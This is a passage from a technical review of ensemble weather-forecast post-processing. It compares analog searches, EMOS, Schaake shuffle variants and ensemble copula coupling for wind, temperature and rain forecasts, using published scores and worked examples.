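| Analogs, one search per member | 1.688 | 1.728 | 1.251 | 1.301 |

Every method corrected most of the raw ensemble's lack of spread. The EMOS forecasts were still slightly too narrow, and most of the analog forecasts were slightly too wide.

The version with all members had less spread and lower average winds than the versions with summaries. A flaw in the criterion could produce both. It paired members by number, so that member 3 was compared with the past member 3, and this kind of matching favours past days with a small spread, which probably tend to have light winds. Odak Plenković and colleagues treated the members as exchangeable because earlier work had found little harm in doing so, but a search that pairs members by number still depends on the numbering. A version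 that sorted the members first might have scored better.

Searching separately for each ensemble member took the most computing and did no better than searching with the control run. Odak Plenković and colleagues suggest that this version inherits the raw ensemble's faults, including too little spread. But in their own results it had more spread than error in both months, as one would expect from pooling separate searches. Duplicate days may also have reduced its skill, because it kept only one analog per member and several members can pick the same day. However, using five analogs per member did not improve the forecast enough to justify the extra computing, so a shortage of analogs is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

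The published reliability diagrams for wind above 5 m/s cover the raw ensemble, both EMOS versions, and two analog versions, one using means and spreads and the other using all members. The two analog versions were almost perfectly reliable in January and slightly overconfident in July, with no significant difference between them. The full EMOS was slightly underconfident at probabilities up to 50 percent, and the simple EMOS was slightly overconfident above 40 percent. The rank histograms also showed that post-processing had corrected the raw ensemble's lack of spread.

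These checks cannot show whether a search made good use of the spread. In the earlier example with calm and uncertain days, a forecast that ignored the spread also passed them. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues more generally that spread-error and rank-based checks are not enough to establish reliability.

At higher thresholds up to 10 m/s, the analog versions significantly outperformed both EMOS versions. In January, the versions that used means and spreads or all members improved on the raw ensemble at every threshold from 0.5 to 20 m/s, though winds near 20 m/s were so rare that the scores there mean little. The comparison with EMOS was somewhat uneven because the analogs had a correction for strong winds, which shifted the observations upward whenever the raw forecast was among the highest 5 percent. Odak Plenković and colleagues mention that EMOS can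 also be adapted to strong winds, but they did not try it.

### What the abstract concludes and what the scores support

According to the abstract, using summaries such as the mean and spread is "an optimal way to improve the forecast skill" compared with the other analog versions and EMOS, and using all members is not worth the extra computation. The scores support the second point, since 102 values did no better than 12 for this ensemble, this archive and these two months.

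These results do not support the word "optimal". Using the six means alone came within 0.6 percent of the best summary version, and using all members gave the lowest CRPS in January. Odak Plenković and colleagues describe the differences among the analog versions as less pronounced than those between analogs and EMOS. They chose the version with means and spreads as their representative partly because it takes less computation than using all members. They also expect the raw ensemble's spread to improve in future, which would make it a more useful predictor. That expectation is reasonable for later model versions, but it is not a finding about the current one.

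In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiments, *Ensemble post-processing with an analog-based approach*, Odak Plenkovic, Schicker and colleagues (2019) wrote more cautiously that the mean and spread "might be enough". Odak Plenković's doctoral thesis, *Wind speed prediction using the analog method over complex topography* (2020), uses the stronger wording again.

Analogs of the means had a CRPS 5.6 percent lower than the full EMOS in January and 1.8 percent lower in July. The January difference is about nine times the gain from adding the spreads. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using analogs instead of regression in the Alps than for including the spread, at least in winter.

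### Did the spread predict the error?

The spread can help only if it is larger on days when the forecast turns out worse. The published diagrams don't show whether it is, because they compare the average spread with the average error at each lead time. Those averages could match exactly even if the large spreads fell on days with small errors.

This ensemble's spread may be unreliable. In January it was little more than a quarter of the actual error. The raw error was 6.24 m/s at the mountain stations, compared with 1.50 m/s in the valleys, because a 10.9 km grid cannot represent the peaks. All members share that fault, so their spread does not reflect it. The analogs corrected much of it, reducing the error by 3.33 m/s on the mountains and 0.45 m/s in the valleys, but any version of the search can make this kind of correction.

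One can also estimate how much there was to gain. Suppose the true uncertainty varies from day to day with a standard deviation $c$ times its average. For normal distributions and moderate $c$, a forecaster who ignores this variation raises the average CRPS by a fraction of roughly

$$\frac{c^2}{4}.$$

In the example with calm and uncertain days, $c$ was 0.5 and the loss was about 6 percent. If the uncertainty varies by 20 percent around its average ($c = 0.2$), the loss is only 1 percent. The gain of 0.5 to 0.6 percent in Austria would correspond to $c \approx 0.15$ if the spread measured the uncertainty exactly and matching it had no drawbacks. Neither is true, so the real variation may have been larger. The wind forecast also reflects part of this variation, because strong winds are harder to predict than light ones.

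Regression studies found the same thing long before. Jewson (2003), in *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs*, fitted four models to a year of ECMWF temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport. In the fullest one, the temperature $T$ follows a normal distribution

$$T \sim N(\alpha+\beta m,\ \gamma+\delta s),$$

where $m$ is the ensemble mean, $s$ is the spread and the second term is the standard deviation. The other models replaced $m$ with a single member, dropped $s$, or did both. Using the ensemble mean instead of one member improved the fit (measured by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density the model gave to what happened) between four and 100 times as much as adding the spread did. The ratio was lowest at short lead times. A six-day forecast from the mean was about as good as a four-day forecast from one member.

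Jewson scored the models on the same year that he used to fit them, which normally favours the more complicated model. He did so because the spread brought no detectable benefit on new data. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, he warns that a significant link between spread and forecast error does not guarantee better forecasts, because the link may be too weak to justify the extra coefficient. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, he lists possible reasons why the spread helped so little, including that it barely changed from day to day and that he may have been using it in the wrong way.

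### Was the archive too short, or the weight wrong?

The search had 731 days, covering two years, to choose from. By the earlier box calculation, if the 102 features had been independent, the 17 closest days would have been nearly random and the forecast would have drifted towards climatology. It did not, so the 17 values for each variable must have risen and fallen largely together. Searching on all members was therefore much like searching on the six means with some extra detail, which explains why the two scored almost alike.

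The six spreads are a harder case because a spread can vary independently of its mean. If all twelve features were independent, matching them as closely as two years of data match six would take

$$\frac{17}{(17/731)^2} \approx 31{,}400 \text{ days},$$

or 86 years. Real features are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but two years is still short. The small gain from the spreads is therefore a net result. The spreads may have carried useful information that the looser match on the means then partly cancelled.

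A search with fewer predictors would have better tested whether adding the spread helps. With one variable, adding the spread raises the number of features only from one to two, and two years of data can supply close matches for both. The study had no analog version that used only the mean wind, or only the mean and spread of the wind. It used the spread only alongside eleven other predictors.

Tuning the multiplier separately for each station gave the spreads a fair chance to affect the search, but it used only 62 days, the same days used to choose the weights of the means. Some stations probably got a multiplier that suited those two months by luck. Because the spreads shared one multiplier, giving more weight to a useful wind spread also gave more weight to the precipitation spread, unless the mean precipitation had a weight of zero. The paper describes no separate tuning for the 102 member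 values, which may have put that version at a disadvantage.

### Member-by-member searches for rain in Uganda

Mugume, Mesquita and colleagues (2018) report a result that points the other way in *Improving Quantitative Rainfall Prediction Using Ensemble Analogues in the Tropics*. They simulated daily rainfall at 21 Ugandan stations from March to May 2013, using 18 members built from three schemes for representing thunderstorms, with different starting times and settings. Their archive was a single earlier season, March to May 2006, which they chose because the Pacific was in a similar state.

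One method looked for past days with the same ensemble-mean rainfall and used the rain observed on them. The other found an analog for each member separately and averaged the resulting observations. If a search found no match, the program kept the model's own value. The station tables give the following averages:

| Forecast | Root-mean-square error (mm) | Mean error (mm) | Stations with a smaller error than the raw mean |
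|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble mean | 10.02 | −1.28 | – |
| Analogs of the ensemble mean | 10.07 | −0.30 | 13 of 21 |
| Analogs of each member | 9.90 | 0.21 | 17 of 21 |

Searching member by member reduced the error by 1.6 percent compared with searching by the mean. Mugume and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods. They report that the bias improved significantly over the raw mean at the 99 percent level, but their p-value of 0.016 meets only the 95 percent level.

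The two methods also differ in how many observations they average. A forecast built from 18 searches is smoother than one built from a single search, and smoother forecasts tend to have a smaller root-mean-square error even if the members contain no extra information. With only 92 archived days, many searches may also have found no match and returned the model's value. The study evaluated single-valued forecasts, so it gives no evidence on calibration or sharpness.

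Still, a benefit is more plausible here than in an ensemble with one model version, because the three thunderstorm schemes had different biases and a separate search for each member can correct each one. Hamill and Whitaker, whose members shared one model, found that matching each member lost skill beyond the first day. Eckel and Delle Monache's hybrid method, which also used a single model configuration, worked better for temperature than for wind.

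### Evidence from outside analog forecasting

Neural networks could find patterns among the members that no distance formula captures. *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) compares two networks for temperature. One learned how much weight to give each member in each weather situation, and the other received only the ensemble mean and variance. With a similar number of parameters, the second did as well or slightly better. The paper leaves open whether the members contain no further useful information or whether nobody has yet found an efficient way to extract it.

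Newer analog studies do not seem to have addressed this question. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Weeks 1-2 Forecasts of 2-m Temperature in the Sierra Nevada, California*, applied the analog ensemble to an American ensemble reforecast and cut the temperature error by 60 percent one day ahead and 20 percent 15 days ahead. Their summary includes no comparison of matching the mean, the spread and the members. Because a long reforecast archive already exists, such a comparison would require little more than computing time.

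### An experiment that would decide

To separate the explanations, a researcher would vary the length of the archive and the weight of the spread and hold everything else fixed. A toy model is a good place to start, because it can produce an archive of any length. Messner and Mayr (2011) compared analog methods in the Lorenz 96 model, which consists of variables $X_k$ arranged in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude:

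$$\frac{dX_k}{dt} = X_{k-1}\left(X_{k+1}-X_{k-2}\right) - X_k + F.$$

The first term moves disturbances around the ring, the second damps them, and the constant $F$ supplies energy. In a two-scale version, each variable also interacts with small, fast ones. If the two-scale version represents the real atmosphere and a simpler version produces the forecasts, the forecasts have errors from the model as well as from chaos.

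Before any analog search, the researcher should check whether the spread predicts the error by sorting forecasts with similar means into groups by spread and computing the error in each group. If the error is the same in every group, using the spread will not improve the analog search, even with a longer archive. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) uses a similar spread-error framework to check ensembles in this model.

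The main test would then run as follows:

1. Fix the ensemble, the target days, the number of analogs and the weights of the means.
2. Build archives of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 years' worth of forecasts.
3. For each archive, run the search with spread weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 relative to the mean, after dividing each feature by its own standard deviation.
4. Repeat every run with scrambled spreads, in which each day has the spread of another day with a similar mean.
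5. Choose the best weight on one set of days and score it on another.

A scrambled spread is as hard to match as a real one but contains no information about the day. The loss from adding it is therefore the effect of matching on one more feature, and the difference between the real and scrambled versions is the value of the information. If the archive was too short in Austria, this loss should shrink as the archive grows while the value of the information remains, so the best weight for the spread should rise. If the spread was uninformative, the real and scrambled versions should score alike at every archive length. It is also possible that the real spread scores better even with a short archive, but only at a weight that 62 days of tuning cannot find reliably.

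The same steps work with real forecasts from a reforecast archive, but the test period has to be longer than two months. Suppose the CRPS difference between two versions, averaged over all stations, varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percent. After 62 independent days, the average difference still has a standard error of 0.4 percent, almost as large as the expected gain of 0.5 percent. Reducing the standard error to half the expected gain takes 144 independent days. Because consecutive days have similar weather, the test period must then cover at least a full year. The evaluation should include the CRPS and separate rank histograms for days with small and large spreads.

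## Does choosing similar dates improve joint calibration?

Past dates with similar forecasts should provide a better dependence template than random past dates, and they did in Schefzik's test on temperatures in three cities. In a later, much larger test by Lakatos and colleagues, similar dates never significantly outperformed ensemble copula coupling, which needs no archive for its template.

### How a template pairs the values

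In an invented example, EMOS gives three equally likely temperatures for tomorrow in Vienna (28, 30 and 32 °C) and three in Bratislava (27, 30 and 33 °C). These values do not show which Vienna temperature goes with which Bratislava temperature. The Schaake shuffle takes the pairing from the observations on three past dates. On the first date in the table, Vienna had its highest temperature of the three dates and Bratislava its second highest, so the first member of the new ensemble gets 32 °C for Vienna and 30 °C for Bratislava. Ensemble copula coupling works the same way but uses the ranks of the raw ensemble members.

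| Template | Vienna (°C) | Bratislava (°C) | Ranks | New member (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past date 1 | 26 | 27 | 3, 2 | 32, 30 |
| Past date 2 | 21 | 19 | 1, 1 | 28, 27 |
| Past date 3 | 24 | 29 | 2, 3 | 30, 33 |
| Raw member 1 | 29 | 30 | 1, 2 | 28, 30 |
| Raw member 2 | 31 | 32 | 3, 3 | 32, 33 |
| Raw member 3 | 30 | 29 | 2, 1 | 30, 27 |

Copula coupling and the Schaake shuffle both give each city a one-in-three chance of reaching 32 °C. The chance that both cities reach 32 °C is also one in three with copula coupling, because it puts the two hot values in the same member, but zero with the Schaake shuffle, which puts them in different members.

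Copula coupling takes its template from today's forecast, so it reflects today's weather. It works well only if the model represents the dependence correctly, and in its basic form the new ensemble can't have more members than the raw one. The shuffle can produce an ensemble of any size if there are enough past observations, but its basic form doesn't use today's forecast.

### Why random dates give too much dependence

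If the three past dates fell in January, April and July, both cities would be coldest in January and warmest in July. The shuffle would then pair the lowest values with each other and the highest values with each other. The template would contain the seasonal cycle, which is not part of the uncertainty in tomorrow's forecast.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the two cities share a seasonal cycle with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and their day-to-day departures from it have a standard deviation of 4 °C and a correlation of 0.7. Over the whole year, the observed temperatures then have a correlation of 0.94. Suppose also that tomorrow's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C in each city and a correlation of only 0.4. The next table shows how uncertain the two cities' average temperature and the temperature difference between them would be with each template.

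| Template | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average (°C) | Standard deviation of the difference (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates from the whole year | 0.94 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Random dates from the same season | 0.70 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| Correct dependence | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| No dependence | 0 | 1.06 | 2.12 |

Choosing dates at random from the whole year makes the difference between the cities look three times as certain as it is. Restricting the dates to the season, as Clark and colleagues did in the original shuffle, removes part of the error. But a template of July dates still includes the variation between hot and cool spells, even though tomorrow's forecast largely determines which to expect.

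Analogs from an unlimited archive would have the right dependence. In a short archive, the model's forecasts for the selected days differ. Some were warmer than others in both cities, which adds dependence between the cities that does not belong in tomorrow's forecast. The worse the matches are, the more the template resembles one made from random dates.

### Choosing dates by their observations

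Schefzik's similarity-based shuffle (SimSchaake) ranks past dates by the means and spreads of their forecasts. In *A method for preferential selection of dates in the Schaake shuffle approach*, Scheuerer, Hamill and colleagues (2017) object that this can use only dates with an archived forecast, while observation records often go back much further. They also point out that forecasts many days ahead often have little resemblance to what happens, so matching them becomes less meaningful as lead time grows. A criterion that covers many lead times would need to give the later ones less weight.

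Their alternative, the minimum divergence Schaake shuffle, ignores past forecasts. It looks for a set of dates whose observations, taken together, have nearly the same distribution as today's calibrated forecast in every margin. The divergence for one margin is

$$D = \int\bigl(F_H(x)-F(x)\bigr)^2dx,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the calibrated forecast and $F_H$ is that of the observations on the chosen dates. This is again the integral for the rise in expected CRPS, so the method selects the dates whose observations would do best as a substitute for the calibrated forecast.

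For instance, the calibrated forecast for one river basin might consist of the values 0, 4 and 20 mm of rain. A set of three dates with 0, 5 and 18 mm has a divergence of 0.33 mm from this forecast, while a set with 1, 5 and 6 mm has a divergence of 1.78 mm, because none of its dates was very wet. The divergence compares the whole set with the forecast, since a dry day is useful only if the set also contains wet ones, whereas an analog search judges each past day separately.

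Scheuerer and colleagues applied the method to temperature and rain in four Californian river basins, with forecasts up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. It works in three stages:

1. The program lists all dates within a 91-day window around the calendar date in 60 other years, about 5,500 in total.
2. It drops dates on which the observed temperatures too often fell outside the forecast's 99 percent intervals, which leaves about 500.
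3. It removes dates whose absence lowers the total divergence for rain, summed over all places and lead times, and repeats this in nine rounds until 60 dates are left.

There are too many possible sets of 60 dates to try them all, so the method has to eliminate dates in rounds. It also handles long lead times, because the calibrated forecast two weeks ahead is close to the local climate. Almost any varied set of dates fits that forecast, so the margins at that lead time have little influence on the selection.

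### Similar dates against random dates

Schefzik used 50-member ECMWF forecasts of temperature one day ahead for Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest on 3,985 days between 2003 and 2013. EMOS calibrated the forecasts for each city using the latest 50 days. The search for similar dates covered all available days since the beginning of 2002, so the archive grew from one year to twelve. The table gives the average scores for the three cities together and the shape of the average rank histogram.

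| Source of the dependence | Energy score | Variogram score | Rank histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble, not calibrated | 2.241 | 0.333 | U-shaped |
| None (values paired at random) | 1.976 | 0.323 | U-shaped |
| Random dates | 1.998 | 0.300 | Hump-shaped |
| Ranks of the raw ensemble (copula coupling) | 1.957 | 0.270 | Nearly flat, slight excess of low ranks |
| Similar dates | 1.952 | 0.265 | Closest to flat |

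Calibrating each city separately lowers the energy score by 12 percent, which is most of its total improvement. The same step lowers the variogram score by only 3 percent, and using similar dates to restore the dependence between cities lowers it by another 18 percent.

Choosing dates at random gave a worse energy score than using no dependence. The hump in the histogram for random dates shows that they made the dependence too strong, as in the calculation above. When temperatures in the cities always rise and fall together, the members range from cold everywhere to hot everywhere, so an observation that is warm in one city and cool in another falls in the middle of the ensemble. With no dependence, a day that is hot in all three cities instead lies beyond nearly every member.

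Lakatos and colleagues found the same weakness in random dates for temperature. They joined forecasts for one to ten days ahead at 4,160 stations around the world, and the ordinary shuffle's energy score was not clearly better than that of EMOS without any dependence. They attribute this to the season, since typically 23 percent of the dates in the ordinary shuffle came from the same season as the forecast, about what chance would give, compared with 43 percent in their simple version of the minimum divergence shuffle. Their version kept dates on which at least six of the ten observed temperatures were within the 99 percent intervals and drew from them at random.

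Neither test shows how much of the gain comes from the season alone, because both compared similar dates with random dates from an archive that covered whole years. The results from California suggest that the season matters a lot. There, the ordinary shuffle used the same calendar date in 60 other years, and choosing dates by minimum divergence instead only slightly improved forecasts of temperature averaged over a basin and three days. In the Russian River basin, it raised the CRPS skill score averaged over lead times from 0.288 to 0.295 in January and left it unchanged at 0.252 in July.

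The choice of dates mattered more for temperature differences between parts of the Russian River basin, for which the minimum divergence shuffle had a clearly better variogram score. Its skill was still close to that of the climatological reference, because the model could hardly predict these differences.

Wind has a weaker seasonal cycle, and Lakatos and colleagues found that random dates did at least as well as similar ones. At 4,388 stations, the mean reliability index of the joint rank histograms was about 0.64 for random dates and 0.671 for similar dates, compared with 1.029 for the raw ensemble. The energy scores of the two methods were also close.

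### Similar dates against the ensemble's own ranks

Beating random dates is a weak test, because copula coupling is just as easy to apply. In Schefzik's test, similar dates beat copula coupling by 0.3 percent on the energy score and 2 percent on the variogram score. Enlarging the new ensemble from 50 to 80 members, which basic copula coupling cannot do, changed the scores for similar dates very little. Schefzik reports no significance test for these differences.

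Lakatos and colleagues tested for significance at each station. For temperature, copula coupling had a significantly better energy score than similar dates. It also had the lowest variogram score, although its lead over similar dates was often not significant. For wind, neither score showed a clear difference.

The methods rank differently on the reliability index for temperature. The mean index was 0.357 for similar dates, 0.425 for the minimum divergence shuffle and 0.442 for copula coupling, which barely improved on the raw ensemble's 0.451. Sampling noise alone would give an ensemble with perfect joint calibration an index of about 0.1 over this number of days, so every method was still clearly miscalibrated.

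A template can be better calibrated and still have a worse score. Both methods use the same calibrated values for each day, so only the pairing differs. The ranks of the raw ensemble contain information about today's weather, for example that a front will arrive on either the fourth or the fifth day. Similar dates from a short archive may contain little of this information but have about the right dependence on average. The histogram measures whether the dependence is right on average, while the energy score also improves with information about the particular day. For a single variable, a calibrated climatology differs from a sharp forecast in the same way.

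Lakatos and colleagues describe the histograms for forecasts without dependence as hump-shaped for all three variables they studied, while Schefzik's was U-shaped. A U shape is expected when a forecaster ignores positive dependence. A hump could arise if the separate EMOS forecasts were too wide, but Lakatos and colleagues did not print the histograms. The reliability index does not depend on whether the histogram is U-shaped or hump-shaped, so the comparison between methods stands.

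*Simulation-based comparison of multivariate ensemble post-processing methods* (Lerch, Baran and colleagues, 2020) shows when one source of dependence should outperform the other. The study generated artificial forecasts and observations for five margins with known correlations, using 50 ensemble members and 1,000 test cases, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The shuffle drew its dates at random from the earlier cases.

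When the true correlation stayed the same, the two methods did not differ significantly if the ensemble had the right correlation, and the shuffle's advantage grew with the error in the ensemble's correlation. A second experiment with rain-like distributions gave similar results.

The results changed when the true dependence varied over time. In one version, the correlation varied and the means of all five margins rose and fell together, like temperatures over a year. Copula coupling did significantly better than the shuffle, even when the ensemble's correlation was somewhat wrong, and the shuffle did better only when the error was large. When only the correlation varied, copula coupling was still better at high correlations, but at low or medium correlations the differences were rarely significant.

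Lerch and colleagues suggest that similarity-based selection may fix the shuffle's weakness when the dependence changes, but they did not test it. Their experiments imply that this selection can help only if the true dependence varies from day to day and the features in the similarity criterion reflect that variation. If the dependence varies only with the season, choosing dates from the right season is enough.

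### Rain and tied ranks

Rain causes a problem that temperature does not, because many observations are exactly zero and cannot be ranked against each other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of Three Schaake Shuffle Schemes*, give the example of a place where it rains in 30 percent of periods. Of 50 past dates, about 35 are dry. If today's calibrated forecast has rain in 40 of its 50 members, about 25 of the wet values must be assigned at random to dry dates. Neighbouring places get different random orders, which weakens the dependence that the template is supposed to supply.

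*Generating Calibrated Ensembles of Physically Realistic, High-Resolution Precipitation Forecast Fields* (Scheuerer and Hamill, 2018) shows the effect on maps of north-western California for 19 January 2010, a very wet day. The ordinary shuffle produced noisy patches wherever the past date had been dry. In another area, the past date had only a trace of rain, but nearly all the other dates had none, so the trace ranked highest and the shuffle turned it into as much as 70 mm.

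Because dates chosen to fit a wet forecast contain fewer zeros, the minimum divergence shuffle strongly reduced the random ordering in wet situations. It increased it in dry ones, when it picks mostly dry dates. Scheuerer and Hamill therefore chose and reordered the dates on the model's coarse grid, which reduced the number of margins from 13,048 to 44. They then multiplied each past rainfall map by a smooth function so that its averages over the coarse cells matched the calibrated amounts. This keeps the fine detail of a real rainfall map and avoids ranking individual points. The new maps represented rainfall at scales smaller than the model grid better than the ordinary shuffle or copula coupling did.

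Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to select dates for rain forecasts. They used 11-member reforecasts for the mid-Atlantic United States from 1997 to 2013, covering the first three days in six-hour steps on a grid of about 19 km. The first version used dates near the same calendar day in other years, the second took its ranks from the ensemble, and the third chose dates with similar ensemble-mean rainfall maps, averaged over larger areas. The third version did not use the ensemble spread, so it tests similarity in general rather than Schefzik's criterion.

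The ranking depended on the measure:

- The dates with similar forecasts and the seasonal dates reproduced the observed correlations between places about equally well. The ensemble's ranks did best over short distances.
- Both sets of dates reproduced the correlation between successive six-hour periods better than the ensemble's ranks did.
- The ensemble's ranks came closest to the observed map of average rainfall, followed by similar dates and then seasonal dates.
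- The Brier skill score and the CRPS for area averages hardly distinguished the three methods.

Wu and colleagues conclude that similar dates are a better choice than seasonal dates, but they don't say whether similar dates or the ensemble's ranks are better overall. All three methods became less reliable as the area grew. When the forecast probability of heavy rain over a large area was high, such rain occurred even more often than forecast. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because tied ranks are ordered randomly, which scatters the largest values among different members and lowers the wettest area averages.

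In a storm on 16 April 2011, the observed regional average was 12.0 mm in six hours. The wettest of 11 members had 9.2 mm with seasonal dates, 6.8 mm with similar dates and 7.0 mm with the ensemble's ranks. Increasing the ensemble with similar dates to 50 members raised its wettest member to 10.2 mm. One storm isn't enough to rank the methods, but this one shows that ensemble size can matter more than the choice of dates.

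The results from California also show the effect of ensemble size. The next table gives the CRPS skill score over climatology for January rain, summed over three days and averaged over each basin and all lead times.

| Basin | Same calendar date, 11 members | Minimum divergence, 11 members | Copula coupling, 11 members | Same calendar date, 60 members | Minimum divergence, 60 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
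| Russian River | 0.245 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.261 | 0.287 |
| Eel River | 0.249 | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.284 |
| American River | 0.219 | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.253 |
| Merced River | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.221 | 0.248 |

When each method had 11 members, copula coupling was slightly ahead in every basin, but minimum divergence did best overall because it could use 60. Scheuerer and colleagues also built 66 members with copula coupling by reordering six random samples, but this lowered its skill in three of the four basins. Choosing the dates helped about as much as enlarging the ensemble, since 11 chosen dates matched or slightly beat 60 dates from the same day of the year. The gain was largest in the first week. After that, copula coupling lost skill fastest, because the raw ensemble's rain patterns no longer resembled real ones. The chosen dates also gave better streamflow forecasts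 than the ordinary shuffle.

For daily rain at 2,917 stations, Lakatos and colleagues found that choosing similar dates was one of the two best methods on the reliability index. The other was dual copula coupling, which adjusts the raw ensemble's ranks for the way its past errors were related from one day to the next. On the energy and variogram scores, choosing similar dates did not differ significantly from ordinary copula coupling. Lakatos and colleagues left out the minimum divergence shuffle for rain because it took too much computing.

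### Why the two main tests disagree

Schefzik and Lakatos et al. agree that similar dates are better than random ones for temperature. They disagree about whether similar dates are better than copula coupling, and several differences between their tests could explain this.

One possible explanation is the length of the archive. Lakatos and colleagues searched only a rolling window of 365 to 1,816 days, so about one day in 7 counted as similar for wind, one in 14 for temperature and one in 35 for rain. In Schefzik's test, the share of days counted as similar fell from about one in 7 at the start to one in 88 at the end. If a short archive is the problem, similar dates should do worst for wind and best for rain. The reliability index fits this pattern, but wind also has the weakest seasonal cycle, so the effects of archive length and seasonality are hard to separate.

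The number of margins makes the short archive more of a handicap. Three cities within about 200 km of each other usually have similar weather, while the weather on day two is only weakly related to the weather on day nine. If the three cities amounted to two independent features and the ten lead times to five, the box calculation used earlier would have the similar dates covering 14 percent of each feature's range in Schefzik's test, with an archive of 2,400 days, and 59 percent in the temperature test by Lakatos and colleagues. These feature counts are guesses, but the ten lead times probably do have more independent features than the three cities.

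The criterion also gives the mean for the tenth day the same weight as the mean for tomorrow, although the tenth-day forecast is much less informative about the outcome. The variances in the version printed by Lakatos and colleagues give the later days still more influence. This weighting would select dates that match well on the least informative days.

The scores are a less likely cause. The energy score, which both tests used, also gave different rankings, so the weights in the variogram score can't be the whole explanation. Schefzik's variogram score gives more weight to nearby places, so the pair Vienna and Bratislava, 50 km apart, accounts for about two thirds of the weight. With equal weights, the score depends mostly on days that are far apart and only loosely related, because only 9 of the 45 pairs among ten lead times are successive days.

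The forecasts that Lakatos and colleagues used go back to January 2002, so a forecaster could test the effects of the archive and the criterion without new data. The search would cover all earlier dates instead of a rolling window. The forecaster would run it with variances and with standard deviations, in each case separately for the first three lead times and for all ten. The ordinary shuffle would have to draw its dates from the same season, so that any remaining advantage of similar dates came from the weather situation.

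Machine learning may make choosing dates unnecessary. Lakatos and colleagues cite Dai and Hemri (2021), who applied generative adversarial networks to cloud cover. In this method, one neural network produces maps and a second learns to distinguish them from observed ones. The first network produces the margins and their dependence together, so it needs neither a template nor a similarity criterion.
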